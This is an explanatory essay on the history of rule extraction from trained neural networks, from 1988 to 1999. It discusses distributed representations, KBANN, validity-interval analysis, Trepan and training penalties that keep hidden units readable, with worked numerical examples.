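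Rotating the axes made the toy network readable, but it doesn't work for this one. When the shapes match, the same single unit is on whether the jacket is red or any other colour, so the colour can't be recovered from the on-or-off values. No weighted sum of the three units with a single cut-off can pick out "shapes match" either, because it would have to pass the cut-off when any one unit is on but not when none is. Each unit's weight would then be enough by itself, so two units together would also pass the cut-off, even though two units on means that the shapes differ.

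### Four different faults

The disappointing rules in these examples have several faults that can occur separately, although people often explain such rules by "distributed representation" alone. These faults have different remedies, only some of which involve a change of basis.

One fault is the use of graded activations, which an on-or-off rule captures only in part. The generation unit in Hinton's family-tree network has a clear meaning, but such a rule loses some of it. The lost information can be substantial. If the nonzero weights into the hidden units of the MONK-1 network all have size 1, and the units use tanh, the sum of their activations is −1.23 or −2.52 for robots with red jackets and −0.53 or 0.76 for the others. A cut-off at −0.9 then recovers whether the jacket is red, which the on-or-off values had lost. Thrun, who was first author on the MONK's comparison, noted elsewhere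 that binary activations make unit-by-unit extraction easier and that some methods used special training to get them. More cut-offs may also help. A change of basis removes intermediate values only if they come from mixing, as they did in the toy network, so it would not help with the generation unit.

A concept may also be spread over several units, none of which is enough alone. Suppose that three hidden units respond to the thickness of a tumour, one activating above 3, another above 5 and the third above 7. Each unit has a correct rule that a physician can read, but each rule gives only partial information about the thickness. A change of basis helps here, because the sum of the three activations rises with thickness.

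When one unit takes part in several concepts, its rule is no longer readable. The rule for h₁ in the toy network must include both a and b, even if a reader wants to know about only one. A change of basis can separate the concepts if each varies along its own direction and no direction is a linear combination of the others. This requires at least as many units as concepts. When there are more concepts than units, the case that the modern theory of superposition addresses, the directions cannot all be independent. Each concept must also have a direction, and "shapes match" has none in the constructed MONK-1 network.

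Finally, several units may represent the same concept, like the three units that turn on together only for dogs. If each connects to an output unit with a weight of 2, and the output unit has a bias of −3, any two are enough to turn it on. The extractor therefore produces three rules, h₁ ∧ h₂, h₁ ∧ h₃ and h₂ ∧ h₃, where a person would write "dog". All three are correct and easy to understand, but they also cover cases that never occur, such as two dog units being on while the third is off. A change of basis puts the shared activity on one axis and leaves nothing on the other two, but merging the three units into one with a weight of 6 would work just as well.

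Of these faults, only the mixing of concepts makes the rule for a single unit hard to interpret. The others make the rules less faithful, less complete or more numerous. A training method that drives every activation close to 0 or 1 can cure the first fault completely without reducing the mixing. In the constructed MONK-1 network with large weights, for example, activations are close to 0 or 1, but units still mix concepts.

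### Whether the vocabulary is to blame

Perhaps each hidden unit stands for a good concept that people have no word for, a possibility that Hinton's account of units left open. The toy network can be read this way. The activation h₁ is M when both concepts are true, 0 when one is and −M when neither is, so it shows how many are true. If a and b were the votes of two judges, h₁ would be the tally and h₂ would show which judge was more favourable, and both are ordinary ideas. In Alexander and Mozer's own rules for the second MONK's problem, in which exactly two of the six attributes must have their first value, hidden units likewise had the readable meanings "at least two" and "at least three".

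Symbolic programs can also lack the terms needed to state a rule simply. A program restricted to conditions such as "head square" cannot directly express that two shapes match, and must list the three matching pairs. In the comparison by Thrun and colleagues, a rule-learning program called AQ17-DCI could construct new attributes from the old ones, and its rule for the class was that the head shape equals the body shape or the jacket is red. A related program, AQ17-HCI, also constructed attributes but gave them its own labels. Its rule for the same class had a single condition, that an attribute named Pos16 is false. Without the definition of Pos16, this rule is as opaque as anything a network produces. Pos16 is false when the jacket is red or when the head and body are both round, both square, or both octagonal.

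The objection is partly right. Some opaque labels stand for concepts that people easily grasp once they see the definition, and a hidden unit may be one of these. But H₁ means "at least two of head square, body square, jacket not red". We could call this "squarish" and define "roundish" and "octagonish" in the same way. The class would then consist of all robots that are no more than one of the three. This rule is true and quite short, but it is a poor explanation, because nobody can tell whether a robot is squarish from its shape without checking its jacket, and the new words have no evident use outside this one network.

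The toy network provides a stronger reply, because its vocabulary was complete from the start. Compare it with a second network, whose hidden units are

g₁ = tanh(2wa) and g₂ = tanh(2wb)

In all four cases, g₁ = h₁ + h₂ and g₂ = h₁ − h₂, so with suitable output weights the two networks give exactly the same outputs. The same two words, a and b, are available for describing both networks, yet the rules for the second network's units are simply g₁ ← a and g₂ ← b. The difference in readability therefore comes from how each network divides the two concepts among its units, not from the vocabulary.

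MONK-1 allows a similar comparison. A network with four hidden units could assign one to each of the conditions behind Pos16 and turn its output on when any of those units is on. Its rules would agree with those of the three-unit network on all 432 robots, so both sets would have perfect fidelity. They would also be almost the same size by Craven's measure, which counts references to features and hidden units, with 11 for the four-unit network and 12 for the three-unit network. Neither fidelity nor size clearly separates the two sets, although a person can read the four-unit rules at a glance and has to puzzle over the others. Ordinary training doesn't separate the networks either, because backpropagation rewards correct outputs and both networks produce them.

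## Keeping hidden units meaningful by design, 1988 to 1999

Nothing in ordinary training makes hidden units readable, so researchers who wanted readable units had to add constraints. Some named the units before training. Others limited what each unit could connect to, or penalised weights and activations that did not fit a simple rule. Most unit-by-unit methods that worked in this period relied on one of these measures.

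### Rules that leave out the hidden units

*Medical Diagnostic Expert System Based on PDP Model* (Saito and Nakano, 1988) describes one of the first rule extractors. The program wrote rules directly from a network's inputs to its outputs and never examined the hidden units, so those units could represent anything. Towell and Shavlik explain that Saito and Nakano took this approach because they had no theory of the domain that could supply names for hidden units. To test a rule, the program switched on only the inputs that the rule required to be true and checked that the network gave the diagnosis. It then also switched on the inputs that the rule required to be false, and accepted the rule if the diagnosis disappeared.

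The drawback was the size of the search. To reduce it, Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions in a rule. With 20 inputs, this limit would cut the number of candidate rules from about 3.5 billion to 87,441. They also skipped combinations of conditions that never occurred in the training examples. Even so, they obtained more than 400 rules for one of the network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik thought the method potentially useful but warned that it "may drown researchers in a sea of rules". Craven points out that the limit on conditions could also make rules wrong. If a diagnosis requires three symptoms to be absent and the program allows only two such conditions, it may accept a rule that leaves out the third.

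Saito and Nakano only lacked names for their hidden units. In a distributed representation, a single unit may have no concept to name.

### Units that start with names

Towell and Shavlik obtained names for hidden units by starting from rules. Their program KBANN takes a rough set of rules about a subject, perhaps from textbooks, and builds a network with a unit for each term in the rules. If a rule makes A true when B and C are both true, the program puts large weights on the links from B and C to A. According to Craven, these weights are about 4, or −4 where a rule requires a term to be false. A bias of −6 would then turn A on only when B and C are both on. The program also adds links with weights near zero, so that training can use inputs that the rules omit.

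Before training, the network gives exactly the same answers as the rules. Backpropagation then adjusts it to fit a set of examples, and the extractor turns each unit back into a rule under its old name. This last step assumes that "training does not significantly alter the meaning of units". If training has made the unit for B respond to something else, the extractor will still label it "B".

The starting rules also helped the extractor group weights. To find rules of the form "at least m of these n", the extractor sorts each unit's incoming weights into groups of similar size and treats the links in a group as interchangeable. Weights that start at 4, −4 or nearly zero tend to stay in such groups after training. Weights in randomly initialised networks may not form such groups, and Towell and Shavlik acknowledged in 1991 that these networks violate the method's assumptions.

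Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems in molecular biology. Promoters are short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. Splice junctions are the boundaries between DNA that a cell keeps when it makes a protein and DNA that it cuts out. They had 106 examples for the promoter problem, half of them promoters, and used 1,000 for splice junctions. The original promoter rules required such exact matches that no example satisfied them. The table compares the "at least m of n" rules with ordinary if-then rules that a limited search extracted from the same networks.

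| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules: examples classified correctly | 50% | 61% |
| "At least m of n" rules: fidelity | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary if-then rules: fidelity | 87% | 86% |
| Ordinary if-then rules: number of rules | 322 | 364 |

These fidelity figures come from the training examples, so they are a weaker test than Craven's, which used examples the extractor had not seen. They also hide the fact that the rules reproduced the networks' mistakes less often than their correct answers. When a network misclassified a splice-junction example, the "at least m of n" rules gave the same wrong answer only 31% of the time, and for promoters only 10%. Towell and Shavlik suggested that extraction removes some of the network's overfitting, its adjustment to accidents of the training examples. On new examples, the rules were about as accurate as the networks in both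 problems. This makes the rules more useful to a biologist who wants a better theory than to someone who wants to know why the network makes its errors.

The promoter rules were also short. The nine rules for one network kept the terms "minus 10" and "minus 35", for two sites where an enzyme binds to the DNA. The original rules required every base at a site to match, but the extracted rules accepted a partial match. Towell and Shavlik called the result "somewhat murky" but far easier to understand than the network's 3,000 links.

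The term "conformation", which referred to the twist of the DNA helix, had disappeared because the trained network had learned to disregard it. EITHER, a program that revises rules directly without a neural network, also dropped the conformation rules. Towell and Shavlik concluded that the bases outside the two binding sites matter less than the conformation hypothesis suggests. They could draw a biological conclusion from the network only because its units had names, and the agreement with EITHER is some evidence that the name "conformation" still fitted its unit.

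### How stable the meanings were

Towell and Shavlik grew more cautious about their assumption that units keep their meanings during training. In 1991 they wrote that examining trained networks "validates" it. In their longer 1993 article, they wrote that the meanings "usually are quite stable" and cited work by Richard Sutton in warning that this may not hold in general. They did not measure how much any unit's meaning had changed.

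Sutton's *Two Problems With Backpropagation and Other Steepest-Descent Learning Procedures For Networks* (1986) is mainly about slow learning. Backpropagation is a steepest-descent method, so it always changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Sutton argued that this makes new examples interfere with old learning, because the units most likely to change are those that have already proved most useful.

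The training formula shows why. For one example, the change in the weight from unit j to hidden unit i is proportional to δᵢaⱼ, where aⱼ is the activation of unit j and

δᵢ = aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) Σₖ wₖᵢ δₖ

Here δₖ is the error signal at each unit k that receives input from i. A unit with large outgoing weights receives a large share of the error and so changes more. An outgoing weight of 4 passes back 40 times as much of a given error signal as a weight of 0.1. In a KBANN network, the units with large outgoing weights are the named ones.

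The factor aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) has the opposite effect. It is 0.25 when the activation is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99. A unit that is almost fully on or off therefore changes slowly even if its outgoing weights are large. Named units start out behaving much like switches, which may help explain why Towell and Shavlik usually found that these units kept their meanings.

Their published rules nevertheless suggest that some units had changed their role. The original rules listed four alternative forms of the minus-35 site, any one of which was enough to identify it. In a shortened set of if-then rules, three units that apparently began as such alternatives are only partial evidence, and two of them together indicate the site. This shortened set is rough, misclassifying about a quarter of the examples. "Minus 35" is still a reasonable name for the site as a whole, but a reader would be mistaken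 to treat each of the three units as sufficient on its own.

### When the rules lack a term

The most serious limitation Towell and Shavlik described arises when the original rules lack a term the task requires. Training then modifies existing terms to fill the gap, often changing their meaning greatly. Suppose a set of medical rules has a term for poor circulation but none for diabetes, and the diagnosis depends on both. Training may make the circulation unit respond to high blood sugar as well. The extracted rule for "poor circulation" would then include blood sugar, so it would describe the unit correctly but under a misleading name.

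This is close to the mixing of concepts that makes a unit's rule hard to read in a distributed representation. Towell and Shavlik attributed it to a shortage of terms. They proposed that the program at least flag such rules for review, but said the real remedy was to add hidden units. The added units would have no names, however, the same problem that had led Saito and Nakano to leave hidden units out.

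The rules for splice junctions had this gap. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) added five hidden units to the network and restricted their connections to keep the units readable. Each added unit received input from only about 20 consecutive DNA positions and connected to only one output. The limit of one output prevented two outputs from using the same unit to encode different features, which is one form of the sharing that defines a distributed representation.

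Towell and colleagues named each added unit after the stretch of DNA it covered. For example, "E/I[−20..−1]" took input from the 20 positions before the junction and contributed to the output for exon/intron boundaries, one of the two kinds. Its rule required the bases C, A and G in the last three positions. The name gives the positions the unit covers but not what its pattern does in the cell, and the researchers meant it to be temporary until someone worked that out.

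The added units were also less likely to end up nearly on or nearly off. Units from the original rules almost always did, but the researchers occasionally had to steepen the activation function of the added units during training.

The experiment still succeeded by their standards. The extra units made both the network and the extracted rules more accurate, and the new rules had fewer than six conditions on average. The same conditions tended to reappear when the researchers repeated the training. Of the 20 conditions in one run's rules for the added units, 14 appeared in at least six of the other nine runs. However, any two runs shared 89% of their training examples, so this shows only that the rules stay similar when the data changes slightly.

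Names can also come from the network's outputs. Towell and Shavlik describe a method by Sestito and Dillon that can discover that a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal. It works only if the network already has outputs for "robin", "bird" and "animal", so someone still has to provide every term in advance.

### Should training prevent distributed representations?

In *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, submitted in November 1992, Shavlik (1994) linked these difficulties directly to distributed representations and asked whether researchers need to prevent such representations from evolving during training. Shavlik thought them undesirable in networks whose hidden units begin with a symbolic meaning, because an extractor can reuse the units' names only if each name still fits its unit. Shavlik also suggested that there might be some way to take advantage of them.

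One remedy that Shavlik mentions changes the direction of weight decay. In a KBANN network, ordinary weight decay gradually erases a link that came from a rule unless the examples support that link. Shavlik recommended pulling each weight towards its initial value instead of towards zero, a suggestion that came partly from Hinton. The corresponding penalties are

λ Σ w² and λ Σ (w − w₀)²

where w₀ is a weight's initial value and λ sets the strength of the pull. Under the second penalty, a weight that starts at 4 stays near 4 unless the examples give a reason to move it. This protects the original meaning, but it protects mistakes in the original rules just as well.

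Shavlik also considered keeping a network in the "comprehensible" part of weight space throughout training, but admitted that nobody had defined that part. Several researchers tried to define it by specifying what the weights or activations of a readable unit should look like.

### Penalties and templates

The template method of Alexander and Mozer shows how much training could matter. Because it looks for the ideal weights closest to the trained ones, it works only if the units already behave approximately like rules. In a longer 1999 article, they tried it on the negation problem, a small logic task with 16 input patterns and four outputs. The extracted rules got 56 of the 64 output values right, but the eight errors each fell in a different pattern, so only eight of the 16 patterns had all four outputs right. The rules remained faulty until a training penalty forced the hidden activations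 to be either on or off.

Alexander and Mozer found a similar pattern on the MONK's problems, the artificial tasks about robots. When they trained networks without weight decay, or with more hidden units, the networks still learned the tasks, but the hidden units could no longer be read as rules. A larger network has more ways to divide a task among its units, and only some of them are easy to state.

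Blasig's 1994 method, which Craven describes, went further and pushed every weight towards −6, 0 or 6 and every bias towards an odd multiple of 3. With true-or-false inputs, the net input to such a unit is also an odd multiple of 3. It is therefore always at least 3 away from zero, which keeps the activation above 0.95 or below 0.05. The extractor can then read a rule directly from each unit. For example, a unit with two weights of 6 computes "or" if its bias is −3 and "and" if its bias is −9.

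A unit can fully meet this standard and still mix concepts. For example, the unit H₁ in the constructed MONK-1 network has weights of 6, 6 and −6 and a bias of −3, so Blasig's penalty would leave it unchanged.

Craven and Shavlik used the same strategy to extend the "at least m of n" method to networks that did not start from rules. They trained with a penalty called soft weight-sharing, which pulls each unit's incoming weights towards a few common values. It models the weights as coming from several overlapping bell curves and penalises any weight far from the centre of every curve. Training adjusts the curves along with the weights, so nobody has to choose the common values in advance.

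Craven reports mixed results. On NETtalk, an English pronunciation task, the networks classified 87.0% of new examples correctly and the extracted rules 83.0%, compared with 79.9% for rules from the decision-tree program C4.5. On a promoter task, the figures were 92.1%, 88.9% and 86.5%. On both tasks, the extracted rules kept a little under half of the networks' advantage over C4.5.

The weight-sharing itself contributed less than expected. When Craven extracted rules from networks trained without it, the promoter results were essentially the same. On NETtalk the accuracy hardly changed either, although weight-sharing reduced the total number of conditions from about 725 to 616. With about 17 rules, that still left some 35 conditions per rule on average. Craven also noted that the method "implicitly assumes that individual units correspond to meaningful concepts", and grouping the weights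 does not make units correspond to concepts.

Setiono and Liu (1995) removed as many weights as possible, used weight decay to shrink the rest, and grouped each hidden unit's activations into a few discrete values. They then retrained the network to compensate for the grouping before extracting rules. A unit could have more than two values, which suits a unit like the one that represents generation in Hinton's family-tree network. Craven credits them with concise rules for networks that have few hidden units, but objects that the method relies on many assumptions about the network and its training.

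Tresp and Hollatz, and later Andrews and Geva, replaced the usual hidden units with ones that respond only when the input falls within one region. Each unit translates directly into a rule that states the limits of its region, so extracting the rules requires no search. The architecture makes each unit's behaviour easy to describe in terms of the inputs, regardless of the result of training.

### Whether the readable network is the right one

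Craven objected to such methods mainly because of inductive bias, the preferences that lead a learning method to generalise one way rather than another when several ways fit the examples equally well. A network with special training or a special architecture is likely to have a different inductive bias from a standard one. If the standard network suits the problem better, Craven argued, someone who trains a special one to get readable rules has "dodged the issue" of how to make the better model comprehensible. Thrun had similarly complained that methods which depend on special training, initial weights or architectures cannot handle arbitrary networks trained by backpropagation.

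Towell and Shavlik could reply that a different bias may be better. Shavlik lists several groups whose networks, built from prior knowledge, predicted new examples better than standard networks did. Extracted rules can also do better than the networks they come from. In a test on the MONK's problems, where the task is to classify robots, Towell and Shavlik gave networks slightly incorrect versions of the true rules and increased the number of training examples until every robot was classified correctly. In all but one of the variants where the networks could learn the training examples, the extracted "at least m of n" rules needed fewer examples than the networks. The networks' remaining errors came from many weak links that happened to fit the training examples, and extraction removed these links.

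The same test also supports Craven. For the second MONK's problem, in which exactly two of six conditions must hold, Towell and Shavlik corrupted the starting rules in 15 ways. In seven of these cases the network could not learn its training examples, and replacing a single correct condition with an irrelevant one was enough to cause this. A standard network with random starting weights reliably learned the problem when trained on 47% of the possible robots. Towell and Shavlik had hoped that a network with bad rules would fall back on ordinary learning, but in these cases the rules that gave the units their readable names left the network stuck in a poor solution.

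Researchers who relied on penalties could reply differently, because pruning and weight decay are common remedies for overfitting. Towell and Shavlik noted that pruning had improved predictions on new examples in other work. A penalty chosen for readability may therefore leave accuracy unchanged, or even improve it. The effect depends on the problem, and a fair comparison has to include the best standard network as well as the specially trained one and its rules.

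Craven was still open to designed networks and, with Jeffrey Jackson, developed a program that builds a model one term at a time. Each term is a single condition or a combination of two. The program favors single conditions by dividing a combination's usefulness by the number of conditions in it. The model's answer is a weighted vote of the chosen terms. The terms serve as hidden units, but each has a readable definition before it receives its weight. Craven presented the program as a new way to learn rather than a way to explain an existing network, so users can judge it by its accuracy and readability alone.

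How much the objection matters therefore depends on what the user wants. Someone who needs an accurate and readable model can train several kinds of network and compare them. Researchers who now train language models with most weights set to zero can do the same. But a hospital that already relies on a network may want to know why that network reached a particular diagnosis. Training a more readable network on the same patients would not answer this question, because the two networks could agree on nearly every case and still reach their answers in different ways.

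## The problem stated, and the turn to whole-network rules, 1994 to 1999

Most networks in use in the mid-1990s were trained in the ordinary way, without names, templates or penalties to keep their hidden units readable. Two researchers who wanted to explain such networks described why rules for single units would often fail. Both responded by extracting rules that do not mention hidden units.

### What the rule extractors wrote

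Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, wrote that when a network has a distributed representation, its hidden units typically "do not represent clear, logical entities". Thrun had two objections to requiring people who want rules to build networks suited to extraction. Hardly anyone had designed networks with extraction in mind, so the requirement would exclude most existing networks. It would also discourage distributed, graded representations, which researchers often credited for networks' ability to generalise. Thrun's paper contains no experiment on this second point. The example of chimpanzees and onions in the 1986 chapter by Hinton and colleagues gives a reason to believe it, but some networks with constrained units predicted new cases at least as well as standard ones, so the effect on generalisation probably varies from problem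 to problem.

Craven, citing Hinton, applied the 1986 definition to rule extraction. A single hidden unit may compute a derived feature that matches nothing people in the field recognise, while the features they find meaningful are often spread over many units.

Some unit-by-unit methods assume that hidden units are "locally meaningful", so that people will understand a rule about a single unit. In the same chapter of the thesis, Craven concluded that this assumption often fails. Towell and Shavlik had relied on a version of it when they assumed that units keep their names during training. Craven added that very large networks sometimes give the best predictions, and that describing each of their units takes a very large set of rules. The rule set tends to grow with the network even if the larger network has learned nothing more complicated.

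### More units than features

Craven also wrote, citing Weigend's *On Overfitting and the Effective Number of Hidden Units* (1993), that trained networks often use many hidden units to represent a smaller number of derived features. Rules for individual units then correspond poorly to what the network has learned.

The "effective number" of units has a simple meaning. Write the activations as a table with one row for each training example and one column for each hidden unit. If three units always rise and fall together, their columns are proportional, and the three contain only one independent pattern. Columns in a real network are rarely exactly proportional, so researchers use singular value decomposition, which rewrites the table as a sum of independent patterns with sizes σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_Q, where Q is the number of units. They then keep the smallest number q of patterns that accounts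 for most of the total, for example

(σ₁² + … + σ_q²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_Q²) ≥ 0.95

Santos, Barreto and Medeiros (2010), in *Estimating the Number of Hidden Neurons of the MLP*, credit Weigend and Rumelhart with an early use of this decomposition in 1991. Weigend and Rumelhart found that the effective number of patterns in the hidden activations becomes equal to the number in the weights as training converges, which could signal when to stop. Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, report that Weigend later showed in an experiment that backpropagation learns a problem's eigenvectors, its independent directions of variation, one after another. This suggests the number of patterns in use grows during training and may remain well below the number of units.

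Santos and colleagues tested how far a network can be shrunk using such a count. They trained networks with 10 to 50 hidden units on five data sets, counted the patterns with the 95% criterion, and trained new networks with only that many hidden units, between three and eight. The smaller networks' accuracy on new cases was either higher than that of the originals or less than half a percentage point lower. On a breast-cancer data set, a network with four hidden units did as well as one with 50.

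Caruana and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing outputs. They trained a network with 800 hidden units on NETtalk, the English pronunciation task, and compared it during training with the best networks of 10 to 400 hidden units. Its outputs were closest first to those of the 10-unit network, then the 25-unit network, then the 50-unit network, and so on. A large network stopped early in training may therefore compute nearly the same function as a small one, as Craven suspected, but unit-by-unit extraction would still have to describe every hidden unit in the large network.

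The rules become hard to understand when each of the many units mixes the few patterns in different proportions. Redundancy alone doesn't make a unit hard to read, as the three dog units example showed.

Counting patterns in this way can show that a layer has more units than it needs, but not that it represents more concepts than it has units. A table with Q columns has at most Q independent patterns, so the count can never exceed the number of units.

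### A failure on medical data

Hruschka and Ebecken (1998), in *Rule Extraction from Neural Networks in Data Mining Applications*, reported that descriptions of single units failed badly in one case, and they blamed distributed representation. For each class, their program collected the values that each hidden unit took on examples of that class and grouped them into ranges, rather than forcing units to be on or off. It counted a new example as a member of the class if every hidden unit's value fell within one of that unit's ranges for the class.

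This worked well on measurements of iris flowers, where the network had two hidden units and classified 98% of the flowers correctly, compared with 97% for the rules. On a diabetes data set, the network had eight hidden units and classified 82.6% of the test cases correctly, but the rules were right for only 41% of the examples. Of the 768 people in the data set, 500 did not have diabetes, so always answering "no diabetes" would have been right for 65%, and always answering "diabetes" for 35%. The 41% score suggests that the ranges for diabetes also included most of the people without it.

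A constructed example shows how this can happen. Suppose a case belongs to the class only when h₁ is greater than h₂. Two members of the class have activations (0.2, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.8), so the ranges are 0.2 to 0.9 for h₁ and 0.1 to 0.8 for h₂. A case with activations (0.3, 0.7) falls within both ranges but does not belong to the class. The difference h₁ − h₂ separates members from non-members perfectly, but the range of each unit on its own is almost no help in telling them apart.

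Hruschka and Ebecken then gave the hidden activations to a decision-tree program, which could choose cut-offs that separated the classes. The resulting rule used only two hidden units and classified 76.3% of the examples correctly. They compared this figure with the 41%, but the formulas in the new rule appear to come from a different network, which had three hidden units and classified 78% of its test cases correctly, so some of the improvement may come from the change of network.

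The new rule is also hard to understand. One of its two conditions is that the following quantity is below 0.43:

4.70 − 0.13A − 0.004B + 0.003D − 0.091F − 0.82G

Here A is the number of pregnancies, B the blood glucose concentration, D the skin fold thickness, F the body mass index and G a measure of diabetes in the family. A physician could calculate this quantity but would have no name for it.

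### Six claims

Surveys gave researchers terms for comparing methods. *Understanding the data*, a tutorial by Duch that refers readers to the 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues, lists "translucency" as one way methods differ, meaning whether they analyse individual nodes. Translucency describes the method, which can analyse every node of a network even if the nodes have no separate meanings. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *Truth will come to light*, noted that most techniques so far had extracted rules from feedforward networks.

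Baron suggests in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, a 1994 survey, that researchers were also interested in rules because they wanted a more general form of knowledge. Early studies of networks' internal representations had proved worthwhile, but their findings applied only to particular domains.

The modern account of why single units are hard to interpret combines several claims. The table compares six of them with what three authors or teams wrote about rule extraction. The column for Craven covers the thesis's background chapter, which reviews neural networks and earlier extraction methods.

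| Claim | Thrun | Craven | Hruschka and Ebecken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations are graded | Yes | Yes, often | Implied by the use of ranges |
| A concept spans several units | Implied by "distributed" | Yes, often | Implied by "distributed" |
| A unit serves several concepts | Implied by "distributed" | Yes, possibly many | Implied by "distributed" |
| Rules for single units therefore mislead or explain little | Yes, because units lack clear meanings | Yes, because units are often not meaningful alone | Yes, with a failed example |
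| Better coordinates exist | Not stated | In part: there may be fewer features than units | In part: dividing the space of activations works better |
| Concepts can outnumber units | Not stated | Not stated; cites the reverse case | Not stated |

Craven's version is the most complete. It contains the first four claims explicitly, but the fifth only in part. A network with fewer derived features than units should have a shorter description than a list of its units, but the chapter gives no method for finding one. Hruschka and Ebecken's decision tree considers several units together, but each of its tests uses the activation of only one unit, so it still splits along the units' own axes.

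Researchers who wanted smaller networks were already using axes other than individual units. In *Fast Pruning Using Principal Components*, Levin, Leen and Moody found the principal components of each layer's activations, the directions in which the activations vary most, and used them to remove excess parameters. They wanted to improve generalisation. A direction in which activations vary a lot need not correspond to a concept.

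The sixth claim had a precedent in the 1986 chapter, where Hinton and colleagues calculated that a layer could represent four times as many words as it had word-set units. The rule extractors in the table did not take this up.

### Proving a rule with intervals

Thrun kept if-then rules but wrote them directly from inputs to outputs. The method, validity-interval analysis, tests whether a rule holds for every input it covers. The proof uses the hidden units, so the method requires access to the weights, but the hidden units do not appear in the rule.

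To test the rule "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the answer is yes", the method assumes that some input in those ranges gives the answer no, and looks for a contradiction. It assigns each unit an interval that must contain its activation. A forward phase uses the intervals in one layer to bound the net input of each unit in the next, and narrows that unit's interval where possible. A backward phase uses the intervals in the later layer to narrow those in the earlier one. If any interval becomes empty, no input can satisfy the assumption, so the rule is proved.

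The calculations use linear programming, a standard procedure for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. Because the squashing function always increases, an interval of activations corresponds to a single interval of net inputs, so all the constraints on a layer are linear even though the function itself is not.

The small network for which on-or-off rules gave a wrong answer shows how this method avoids the error. Its hidden unit h has weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. The output unit receives h through a weight of 4, has a bias of −3.5, and answers yes when its net input is above zero. The rule to test is

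y ← x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₅

When the rule's conditions hold, x₃ can raise the net input of h from 1 to as much as 5, so h lies between 0.73 and 0.99. Assuming that the answer is no requires 4h − 3.5 ≤ 0, so h ≤ 0.875. The net input of h can then be at most 1.95, and since it equals 1 + 4x₃, x₃ must be at most 0.24. No interval is empty, so the method does not accept the rule. The remaining interval for x₃ also shows that the rule fails when x₃ is false. If we add x₃ to the conditions, h must be 0.99, which contradicts h ≤ 0.875 and proves the longer rule.

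The backward phase was the main advance over a method by Stephen Gallant, which Craven describes as passing intervals forward only. Suppose that two hidden units depend on one input x between 0 and 1:

h₁ = logistic(4x − 2)

h₂ = logistic(2 − 4x)

The hidden activations h₁ and h₂ always sum to 1, so if the output unit outputs yes whenever h₁ + h₂ is above 0.8, it always outputs yes. Forward intervals alone can't prove this. They give each hidden unit a range of 0.12 to 0.88 but don't capture that the two can't both be at their lowest at once, so they show only that the sum is at least 0.24.

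Thrun's method assumes that the sum is at most 0.8. Each unit is at least 0.12, so neither can be above 0.68, which restricts x to between 0.31 and 0.69. Within that range each unit is at least 0.32, so neither can be above 0.48. This requires x to be below 0.49 for h₁ and above 0.51 for h₂. No value of x meets both requirements, so the rule is proved.

The method can still miss valid rules, because it analyses the layers of weights separately and may allow combinations of hidden activations that no input can produce. But any rule it accepts holds for the network on every input within the rule's ranges, however the hidden units represent the problem.

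A program also needs candidate rules to test, and Thrun describes two ways of finding them. One starts with a single example, for which the rule is certainly true, and gradually widens the ranges as long as the proof succeeds. The other starts with a general rule such as "everything belongs to the class" and splits it into narrower rules whenever the proof fails.

### Rules for a robot arm

Thrun tested the method on a network that modelled a Mitsubishi robot arm with five joints. The network used the joint angles to calculate the position of the arm's tip and its angle to the table. Some combinations of angles would drive the tip into the table and damage the robot, so the rules had to separate safe combinations from unsafe ones. The network had five hidden units and, according to the paper, four inputs, although the arm has five joints. Thrun trained it on 8,192 examples.

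The extraction program repeatedly picked a random combination of angles that no earlier rule covered and widened it into a new rule. One safe position, with joint angles of 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and −20°, produced this rule:

- safe ← second angle ≤ 90.5° and third angle ≤ 27.3°

The program started with an upper and a lower limit for each of the five angles and dropped eight of the ten. The resulting rule covers 17.1% of all possible combinations of angles. An engineer can read it and check it against the arm without knowing anything about the network's hidden units.

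Covering the rest of the space was much harder:

| Rules extracted | Share of the space covered | Average share covered by each rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% | 9.79% |
| 100 | 47.8% | 2.59% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% | 1.20% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% | 0.335% |

According to the paper's text, an average of 11 early rules cover more than half of the space, which contradicts the table, where 100 rules cover less than half. In both versions, a few broad rules cover the easy cases, but thousands of narrow ones are needed near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

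The boundary is strongly curved, while each rule describes a box with flat sides, so no finite number of boxes can completely fill the space on either side. Leaving the hidden units out of the rules had removed the need to name them, but there were still too many rules. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that anyone would ever find a way to turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules.

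### Trepan: a tree learned from the network's answers

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik gave up proof that the description matched the network in order to keep it short. Their program, Trepan, learns a decision tree that imitates the network. It gives the network cases and treats the network's answers as correct, even when they are wrong. It does not use the network's weights or hidden activations.

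An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data as the tree grows, because each test divides the remaining examples. If three successive tests divide 273 patients evenly, only about 34 patients reach each branch. Trepan can make up more patients and use the network to classify them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases, real or invented, to choose each test. It drew the invented values from the distribution of each feature in the training data and made sure each invented case would reach the branch being split. Because it modelled each feature separately, some invented patients may have had combinations of values that real patients rarely have.

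Trepan decides which branch to extend next with the score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of cases that arrive at branch n, and fidelity(n) is how often the tree already agrees with the network there. A branch that 30% of cases reach with 80% fidelity scores 0.06, while one that 5% reach with 50% fidelity scores 0.025. Trepan extends the first, since more of the tree's disagreements with the network occur there.

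The tests in the tree can have the form "at least m of these n conditions". Trepan begins with the best single condition and tries adding others, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. It stops extending a branch once it is highly probable that the network gives nearly all the cases there the same answer. The user can also limit the size of the tree, and Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15 tests.

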